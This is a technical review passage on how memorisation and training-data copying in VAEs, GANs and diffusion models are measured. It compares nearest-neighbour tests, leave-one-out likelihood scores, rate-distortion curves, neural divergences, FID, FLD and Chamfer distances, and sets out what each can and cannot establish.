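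Checking for copies by finding each sample's nearest training image can fail because Euclidean distance compares images pixel by pixel. Shifting an image slightly moves every edge, so a smooth picture of something else can be closer to the shifted image than the original is. A generator that stored shifted training images would therefore pass the test, and a larger training set makes it easier for a shift to change the nearest neighbour. Theis and colleagues suggest using a perceptual distance and showing several neighbours. Neither helps with a model that can produce only a small fraction of all plausible images, none of them close to a training image.

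Distances to training images are more informative with a reference for how close is too close, and Meehan and colleagues use held-out images as that reference. They measure the distance from each generated and held-out image to its nearest training image, then estimate the probability that this distance is larger for a random generated image than for a random held-out one. This probability should be one half, and a lower value indicates copying.

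A model can copy training data in one region and miss the data in another, and the two errors can cancel in the total. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters and test each cluster. For a VAE trained on MNIST, the test statistic, which should be near zero, was −8.54 in one cluster, indicating copying, and +3.30 in another, indicating samples too far from the training data.

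The choice of held-out images can also affect how often a test wrongly flags a model for copying. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) evaluated copying tests on 29 generators whose copying was already known from a direct search, 24 of which copied essentially nothing. When the held-out images were split off at random from the same pool as the training images wherever possible, the test wrongly flagged one of the 24, about as many as expected from its 5% error rate. An official test set doesn't guarantee that rate, because it may differ from the training set for reasons unrelated to copying.

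### Leaving one image out

Another way to look for memorisation is to ask how likely the model would find a training image if it had never seen it. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, turned this into a score. Let $P_A(x\mid\mathcal{D})$ be the density that a training method $A$ gives to $x$ after fitting the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over random starting points and other chance elements of training. The leave-one-out score of training image $x_i$ is

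$$M_i=\log P_A(x_i\mid\mathcal{D})-\log P_A(x_i\mid\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}).$$

A score of 10 nats means that including the image in training makes its density about 22,000 times higher, and a score of zero means that including it doesn't change its density.

Computing this exactly would mean retraining the model without each image in turn. Van den Burg and Williams instead divide the data into ten parts, train on nine of them, and do this for each part and for ten different divisions. That gives 100 models. Each image is in the training set of 90 and missing from the other 10, so the estimate is

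$$\hat M_i=\log\left[\frac{1}{90}\sum_{\text{trained with }x_i}p(x_i)\right]-\log\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{trained without }x_i}p(x_i)\right].$$

The unequal number of models in the two sums affects the score. The size of the training set does not, because all 100 models train on the same number of images. Each sum averages densities, not log-densities, so the model with the highest density dominates it, and the highest of 90 values tends to exceed the highest of 10. If an image's log-density varied at random between models with a standard deviation of 20 nats, its score would average about 16 nats even if leaving the image out of training had no effect on its density.

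### Memorised images in VAEs

Van den Burg and Williams applied the score to VAEs, estimating the densities by importance sampling. If the latent samples come from the encoder, as they usually do, overfitting in the encoder could also raise the scores.

On CIFAR-10, the memorisation scores ranged from about −180 to 900 nats, with a median of 97. Some of the most memorised images looked odd and others looked ordinary, and their likelihoods were similarly mixed. On CelebA, more than half of the 5% of images with the highest scores had log-likelihoods in the central 90% of the range. The model assigned these images about the same likelihood as others only because it had trained on them.

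A model can memorise training data without a visible generalisation gap, as a VAE trained on MNIST showed. Its training and test losses drew apart at a learning rate of 0.001 but not at 0.0001, yet even at the lower rate the highest leave-one-out score was about 80 nats. The image with that score had a log-likelihood of about −178 when left out of training, which made it an extreme outlier, and about −97 when included, which was roughly average for that digit.

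The gap between training and held-out log-likelihood can miss a few memorised images because it is roughly the average of the leave-one-out scores. Each score is the log-likelihood of $x_i$ under models trained with it minus its log-likelihood under models trained without it, so averaging over all images gives the training log-likelihood minus a held-out log-likelihood. If 60 of 60,000 images had scores of 80 nats and the rest had zero, the gap would be only 0.08 nats.

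Stopping training when the gap appears is not a reliable safeguard, because at the higher learning rate the top percentiles of the leave-one-out scores were already large before the losses separated. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the result, so it caps every leave-one-out score.

Van den Burg and Williams also compared the leave-one-out scores with a nearest-neighbour measure on CelebA. For each training image, they divided the distance to the closest validation image by the distance to the closest generated one. The two measures were not strongly correlated. A high leave-one-out score shows that the density the model assigns to an image depends on having trained on it, but not that the model often generates something close to that image.

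### Diffusion models generalise first and copy later

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would reproduce its training set, because its denoiser would be the one that is correct if the training images are the only images that exist. Real diffusion models generate new images only because training does not reach that minimum.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured how long this takes in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 faces and counted one as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality, measured by FID, levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training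 image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces.

A larger training set thus gives a longer period in which the model makes good new images. The delay also occurred when every step used the whole training set, so seeing each image less often does not explain it. Larger networks reached both stages sooner.

Held-out loss gave an early warning of copying in these experiments. The test loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling, and copies appeared some time later. With 32,768 faces, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

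*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same proportionality on CIFAR-10 with networks of about 500 million parameters. The training and validation losses separated as copying began. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set (16,384 images) to 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on the largest set produced no copies if training stopped when the losses separated. A diffusion model for text behaved similarly.

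These studies mostly measured denoising loss, not likelihood. Bonnaire and colleagues used the squared error at a single low noise level, which on its own does not bound the likelihood. Favero and colleagues' text experiment used a validation loss that does bound the likelihood, so its result is the most relevant to held-out likelihood.

### Held-out loss can improve while samples move towards the training set

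By the time a diffusion model reaches its lowest test loss, its samples can already depend on the particular images it was trained on. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and generated images from each with the same random noise. Early in training, the models became more alike, as they should if they are all learning the same distribution. They then began to diverge, well before the test loss reached its minimum. By that minimum, some faces clearly resembled training images, although fewer than 0.1% of the generated faces met the usual definition of a copy.

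Favero and colleagues had found that two such models diverged only when memorisation began. The later experiment averaged over 15 models, and individual runs varied a lot, so a comparison of just two could easily miss an early divergence.

To explain why the test loss misses the drift, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used artificial sequences of symbols whose true distribution is known. Let $x_0$ be the clean sequence, $\hat x$ the best possible prediction of it from a noisy version, and $\hat x_\theta$ the network's prediction. The loss splits into two parts:

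$$-x_0^\top\log\hat x_\theta=-\hat x^\top\log\hat x_\theta-(x_0-\hat x)^\top\log\hat x_\theta.$$

The term with $\hat x$ alone measures how close the network is to the best prediction. The other term depends on how the actual sequence differs from that prediction. These differences average to zero for new sequences, so the term disappears from the test loss. But they don't average to zero for training sequences, and the network can lower its training loss by favouring the examples it has seen. Both terms fell together for a while before the test loss reached its minimum, so the network was getting better at predicting new data while becoming more biased towards its training data.

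The effect became negligible with 70,000 training sequences. It is not limited to neural networks. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) found that the best bandwidth by KL divergence lies in a separate statistical regime when the data have many dimensions. Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain that the shape of the estimate in this regime depends strongly on the individual data points.

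*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Sule, Yu and colleagues trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images. After about a million steps, the models trained on all but the largest set generated only copies of their training images. Validation loss fell throughout training for every set size.

An exact lookup-table denoiser would do very badly on unseen pictures, so these networks must have learned something else. They behaved like the copying mixture, which also handles a noisy new image well but mostly produces copies when it starts from pure noise. The result seems to conflict with that of Bonnaire and colleagues, but they tracked a single noise level, and an average over many levels can hide a rise at one of them. Comparing the validation loss with the training loss might also have revealed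 the copying, since Favero and colleagues identified its onset by where the two losses separated.

### Overfitting without copies

Conversely, a model can overfit its training objective while still making new images. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) compared the denoising errors of strong ImageNet and CIFAR models on training and validation images at each noise level. The gap between the two errors grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets, and eventually the validation error rose. Yet the images taking shape during generation became more similar to both sets, although their similarity was increasingly skewed towards the training set.

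The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply outside them. However, the differences in likelihood between good diffusion models come mostly from very low noise levels. Training and held-out likelihoods could therefore be similar even if the model behaves quite differently on the two sets at the noise levels where a picture's content forms. Kaiser and Kollmann measured only reconstruction error, so this remains to be tested.

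There is also a theoretical reason to distinguish overfitting from copying. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network trained on about as many examples as the data has dimensions. The network can drive the training loss to zero by making sharp local corrections around the training examples, but the generation process almost never encounters these corrections. The samples are therefore not copies, though they are still poor because the network no longer captures the broad structure of the data. The network starts to copy training examples only after much longer training.

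The same analysis shows that denoising loss and likelihood can rank models differently. In one comparison, a training schedule with a worse held-out denoising loss gave a slightly smaller KL divergence from the data to the generated distribution, and therefore a better expected likelihood.

Making the network larger does not remove the problem, although it often does in ordinary regression. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on CelebA. As the networks grew, the test loss, again a denoising loss, fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but it settled above its earlier minimum. Large networks find a solution that works for fresh noise on the training images, but it is close to the lookup-table denoiser. With early stopping, the large networks did better than networks of any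 size trained to the end.

### What each test can establish

A train–test comparison can show that a model fits its training images better than new ones on average, if the images come from a random split and the same estimator scores both sets. It does not show how many images cause the difference or whether the model reproduces any of them. For models without a likelihood, *Feature Likelihood Divergence* makes a similar comparison from samples. It places a Gaussian around each generated image in a feature space, fits the widths, and checks whether the density is higher on training images than on test images. A generated copy of a training image gets a very narrow Gaussian, which gives that training image a very high density and helps to identify it as copied.

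A leave-one-out score can measure how much one training image raises its own density. It can miss duplicates, because removing one copy leaves the other in the training set, and duplicated images are the ones a model is most likely to reproduce. The computation required is also a problem for large models. Sule and colleagues defined the same score for diffusion models but did not compute it. Instead, they retrained two models without their ten most memorised images and compared denoising losses. The difference in loss equals the difference in log-likelihood only if the gap between loss and likelihood is the same for both models.

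Only a search for copies can establish that a model outputs them. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) checked 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and found exact copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10. The search was not designed to find images that combine parts of several training images. The common rule that compares a sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images also misses copies of any image that is duplicated in the training set, because the two distances are then equal.

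A model can retain information about individual training images even if a search of its samples finds no copies. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a diffusion model trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images produced only 4 copies in 50,000 samples, no more than the number of matches with held-out images. Yet a statistic computed from the model for each image separated training images from held-out ones with an AUROC of 0.897. A search can also miss rare copies. If 50,000 samples contain none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the copying rate is about 0.006%, or 60 copies per million samples.

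## What do evaluations other than a single likelihood show about GANs and VAEs?

On MNIST, VAEs reproduce unseen digits more closely than GANs with the same decoder, but measures based on generated samples often give GANs better scores. A copy of the training set also scores better than every trained model on several of these measures, so a good score is not evidence of generalisation.

### Rate and distortion

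Huang and colleagues replaced the single likelihood with a curve that shows how closely a generator can match a held-out image $x$ for each amount of information supplied about the latent input $z$. Let $q(z\mid x)$ be any distribution over latent inputs for this image.

- The *rate* is $R=\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$, the number of nats it takes to specify $z$ to someone who knows only the prior.
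- The *distortion* is $\Delta=\mathbb{E}_q\|x-G(z)\|^2$, the average squared error of the resulting images.

At a rate of zero, $q$ equals the prior, so the images are random samples from the model. Raising the rate brings them closer to $x$, until they reach the closest image the generator can produce.

To trace the curve, we minimise $R+\beta\Delta$ for each $\beta\ge0$. The best $q$ is proportional to $p(z)\exp(-\beta\|x-G(z)\|^2)$, and if $Z_\beta(x)$ is the integral of this expression over $z$, the minimum is $-\log Z_\beta(x)$. With $\beta=1/(2\sigma^2)$, this $q$ is also the posterior under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the log-likelihood of the noisy model is

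$$\log p_\sigma(x)=\log Z_\beta(x)-\tfrac D2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)=-R-\beta\Delta-\tfrac D2\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

Each point on the curve therefore gives the likelihood for one noise level. AIS passes through these posteriors as it moves away from the prior, so a single run can estimate the whole curve with about the same computation as one likelihood.

The one-dimensional example used earlier for AIS, with $G(z)=z$ and $x=2$, gives these exact values:

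| β | Matching σ | Rate (nats) | Distortion | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 5 | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −2.266 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 3.77 | 0.0103 | −2.904 |

In the bottom row, specifying $z$ adds 3.77 nats to the negative log-likelihood, the remaining error adds 0.51, and the height of the narrow Gaussian subtracts 1.38, but the likelihood gives only the total.

AIS estimates of the curve are too high on average, so they tend to make a generator look worse than it is. On MNIST the error was small, with BDMC gaps of at most 0.54 nats for VAEs and 3.72 for GANs. An encoder trained to trace the curves was much less accurate on GANs. Its estimates made a GAN with 100 latent dimensions look worse than smaller ones at every rate, but the AIS estimates contradicted this. AIS is slow, however, and some curves took a week on one GPU. Most curves used only 50 images, although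 the averages hardly changed with 500 MNIST digits.

### The curves of VAEs and GANs

Huang and colleagues compared VAEs and GANs with 2, 10 and 100 latent dimensions and the same decoder architecture on MNIST. They ignored the VAEs' noise model and used only the decoder's output image, so a VAE gained nothing from learning that border pixels are black. The VAEs still had lower distortion at middle and high rates, which agrees with their higher likelihoods under AIS.

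Adding latent dimensions improved the VAEs at high rates but made them worse at low rates. For the GANs, more dimensions reduced distortion at high rates and did no harm at low ones. Huang and colleagues believe that much of a large VAE's latent space produces garbage images, so it takes many nats just to reach a region that produces digits. Adversarial autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct images while a discriminator pushes their latent codes towards the prior, matched the GANs at low rates and came close to the VAEs at high ones.

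The CIFAR-10 experiments covered only GANs. Four variants that used different methods intended to stabilise training had nearly identical rate-distortion curves when they had the same number of latent dimensions. Since each point on a curve fixes a likelihood, these variants would also have nearly the same likelihood at any shared noise level. Likelihood with added Gaussian noise would therefore do little to show whether a new GAN training method is an improvement. On MNIST, however, greater depth lowered distortion at middle and high rates.

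### Two damaged VAEs

To test whether the curves reveal faults that likelihood misses, Huang and colleagues damaged a trained VAE in two ways. They first replaced its prior with a mixture that put 99% of the weight on a Gaussian with ten times the variance and the rest on the original prior, so most samples became garbage. This applies the noise mixture of Theis and colleagues to the latent space. The change can lower the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats, and the high-rate end of the curve barely moved, but the low-rate end got much worse.

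The rate needed to reach any given distortion also rises by at most 4.6 nats. This adds little to a long description of a digit, but at a rate of zero there is no description to rule out the garbage.

Huang and colleagues then blurred the decoder's output. Distortion rose at high rates, as it should, but fell at low rates, which made the damaged model look better there. Squared error explains this, as it did the success of k-means under KDE. At a rate of zero, a model that always produced the average image would have half the distortion of a perfect one. Distortion at low rates therefore rewards blur and lack of variety, so the GANs' good results there are not clear evidence of better samples. They also measured distortion in the features of a trained network, and the comparison between VAEs and GANs came out much the same.

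### An independent critic

Sample-based measures need neither a noise model nor a search for latent inputs. Alongside their Real NVP generators, Danihelka and colleagues trained a separate critic to give high values to validation images and low values to generated ones. The difference between the two averages approximates the earth mover's distance, up to an unknown scale. They did not use this critic to train the generators, so the generators could not adapt to its weaknesses.

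They also applied the critic to training and test images, neither of which it had learned from. If the generator had not overfitted, both sets should be equally far from its samples. The training faces were much closer than the test faces, both for networks trained by maximum likelihood and for those trained as WGANs. Exact likelihood had shown only a small gap between training and validation images for the maximum-likelihood networks and none for the WGANs.

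Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, object that this critic is trained on one set of real images and then scores others, which makes its bias hard to analyse. The objection is stronger for comparisons with the validation set, which the critic can overfit, than for comparisons between training and test images, because the critic was trained on neither.

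The critic also ranked the likelihood-trained networks in a sensible order, with the deepest first, but it scored the shallowest and deepest WGANs about the same. Distances can be compared only between critics with the same architecture and the same limit on their weights. We should also expect the critic to favour WGANs, because it uses the WGAN objective.

### A measure that copying cannot win

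Gulrajani and colleagues argued that a useful measure should allow a useful model to score better than the memorised training set. Many measures fail this requirement because they need so few samples. Suppose a measure gives accurate results from $m$ generated images. If a model has memorised $m^2$ real images, a sample of $m$ of them will usually contain no repeats, and nothing in the sample distinguishes it from fresh data. For a training set of 50,000 images, $m$ is only about 224.

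Their alternative is a neural network divergence, the score of a critic trained from scratch to separate generated images from held-out ones. The critic has three convolutional layers and is trained on about 25 million generated images. If the generator only copies 50,000 training images, each one appears about 500 times, and the critic learns to recognise it. The critic can't memorise images this way if the generator keeps producing new ones.

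They compared a GAN with the memorised training set on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural divergence from training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Neural divergence from test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

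Only the neural divergence from test images ranks the GAN higher. The Inception score does not compare samples with real images, and FID compares only means and covariances, which a modest number of real images can match. On 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet images, 32 memorised images were enough to beat a well-trained GAN on the Inception score and 1,024 on FID, but more than a million were needed on the neural divergence.

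With a critic a quarter as wide, 32,768 memorised images were enough, so the protection against memorisation depends on the critic's size. This may be why *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion and listed neural divergences, along with the Inception score and precision and recall, as not robust to memorisation.

The neural divergence also reverses the usual ranking by likelihood. On CIFAR-10, where a lower score is better, the GAN scored 12.97, the memorised training set 14.62, the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ 16.17 and a VAE 18.11. PixelCNN++ and the VAE therefore did worse than the memorised training set, despite their good held-out likelihoods. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that the GAN may have an advantage because its training objective resembles the measure. The GAN's score is also the best of 64 networks with different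 settings, while the other two model types had only ten training runs each.

The critic can also memorise the test set, because it sees each of the 10,000 images about 2,500 times. To check whether this matters, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against a small test set and one of 1.29 million images, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. This supports comparisons between GANs, but it does not show that any bias from memorisation is equal for GANs and VAEs.

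### Is a held-out set enough?

The memorised training set had an excellent FID against test images, so using held-out data does not by itself penalise copying. Fitting capacity, a measure used in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian and colleagues, 2018), has the same problem. It is the accuracy, on held-out real images, of a classifier trained on labelled images from a generator. On Fashion-MNIST, the best GAN gave an accuracy of 84.4% and the best VAE 81.9%. Over eight training runs, the VAE averaged 80.8% and the GAN 67.8%, because some of the GAN runs failed. A generator that reproduced the real training set would have scored about 87%, higher than any of them.

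Recent diffusion experiments show how much FID depends on the reference images. Urfin and colleagues found that the FID of a model trained on 2,048 faces kept improving after its test loss had begun to rise, and they note that a model that copied its training images perfectly would get a good FID. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), FID improved only until copying began and then got worse. That model was trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, but the reference set was all 60,000 images in the dataset, most of which were not in the training set. Copying a small part of a large reference set reduces variety, which can worsen FID.

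A low FID can't establish good coverage, even if the model hasn't copied its training images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored real ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them. A set of 10,000, less than 1% of the training set, got an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 got 0.85. The score is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so 100,000 real images should get about 0.4. Two generators trained to minimise the distance that FID measures reach 0.39 with 100,000 samples. For one of them, this training improved FID from 1.65 to 0.39 and cut generation from 99 network evaluations to one, but its images moved further from real ones.

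*Feature Likelihood Divergence* places a Gaussian around each generated image and fits the widths to the training images. It then computes its score, FLD, on the test images, to which the narrow Gaussians around copies assign little likelihood. In an experiment that gradually replaced generated images with altered copies of training images, the gap between training and test FLD revealed the copying for every type of alteration, while the corresponding gap in FID was small and erratic. But FLD is more sensitive to poor image quality and lack of variety than to copying, so a model that copies only some of the time can still score well.

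Models do not score well on FLD simply because they have good likelihoods. Among nine models of faces, a latent diffusion model had the best (lowest) score, 4.63, and a VAE had the worst, 9.40, behind GANs such as StyleGAN-XL (5.94). On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 scored 1.98 and StyleGAN-XL 8.46, but DiT-XL/2 had the larger gap between training and test scores, 0.99 against 0.40. The larger VAE that Wu and colleagues tested also combined a better score with a larger gap in its MNIST likelihoods.

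### Distances to the nearest image

Vashist and colleagues propose a pair of simpler scores, called Chamfer distances. The fidelity score is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and the coverage score is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. They measured both in the features of a trained network:

| Model | FID | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance |
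|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| One-step moment matching | 8.11 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion, 250 steps) | 1.92 | 58.00 | 53.91 |

Lower is better in every column. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model have similar FID scores but very different scores on the two distances. The two GANs have the worst coverage of the models tested, which is consistent with the failed reconstructions that Wu et al. and Friedman and Weiss reported. The paper's table doesn't include VAEs, so it can't be used to compare them with GANs.

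A shorter distance is not always better. In a test with 10,000 images in each set and a different feature network, the average distance to the nearest real image was 10.50 for samples from a one-step generator and 10.59 for other real images. The fidelity score has the same weakness that k-means exposed in KDE, because a model can score better than the true distribution by staying close to typical images. The score also cannot detect copying on its own, because copies of real images are as close to the data as real images are.

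Tests for copying compare distances to training images with a held-out baseline, but variety and quality can distort them too. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, the data come from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions, and the model, which has never seen the training points, samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7. The test of Meehan and colleagues returns −9.8, a strong but false sign of copying, because points near the centre are closer to everything. With a standard deviation of 1.3, the result is +10.3. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) points out that a positive value can mean either generalisation or samples so poor that they resemble nothing in the training set.

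The remedy is to test whether samples are closer to the training set than to a held-out set, and to compare the result with those obtained after swapping images between the two sets. This swap test gave p-values of 0.91 and 0.79 for the two models that did not copy training images, and 0.0005 for one that copied a fifth of its samples from the training set.

Some papers now include this kind of comparison when they report FID. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) compares 10,000 generated MNIST digits with the 10,000 test digits and with 10,000 training digits. Precision and recall differed by less than 0.01 between the two reference sets. Using sets of equal size makes the comparison fair but less able to detect copies. The subset contains only one in six training digits, so if 5% of the samples were copies, fewer than 1% of the samples would have their originals in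 it.

### Which models does each measure favour?

Evaluation measures tend to favour models trained on similar objectives. Reconstruction error favours VAEs, scores from a learned critic favour GANs, and a generator trained to minimise FID can match the FID of real images.

| Measure | What it assumes | Held-out data | Family it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate–distortion curve | Squared error reflects what matters in an image | Yes | VAEs, except at low rates |
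| Independent critic | The critic can detect the relevant differences | Yes | Probably WGANs |
| Neural divergence | The critic is large enough to recognise copies | Yes | GANs |
| Inception score | The classifier's categories suit the data | No | Generators of clear, varied classes, including copiers |
| FID | Means and covariances of features are enough | Optional | No fixed family; copiers and models trained on it do well |
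| Fitting capacity | Images that teach a classifier are good images | Yes | GANs by best run, VAEs by average |
| FLD | Gaussians fit the feature space | Yes | Diffusion models over GANs; one VAE came last |
| Chamfer distances | Feature distance reflects likeness | Optional | Diffusion and autoregressive models over GANs |

Researchers can check the measures themselves on data whose true distribution is known. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, treated the distribution of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true one and trained other models on 64 to 65,536 images it generated. They gave the original model and each new model the same starting noise and measured how far apart the resulting images were in a feature space. This probability flow distance is zero only if the two distributions agree.

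As the training set grew, the new models' images looked more like the original's. The distance tracked this improvement consistently, while FID, a version of FID with newer features, and the training and test losses did not. In the run with 65,536 images, the distance fell, rose and fell again during training, while the test loss fell throughout. The evidence for the distance comes partly from the distance itself and partly from looking at the images. The distance also requires a deterministic flow from noise to images for both distributions being compared, so it cannot compare a GAN with a VAE or score either against real photographs, whose distribution is unknown.
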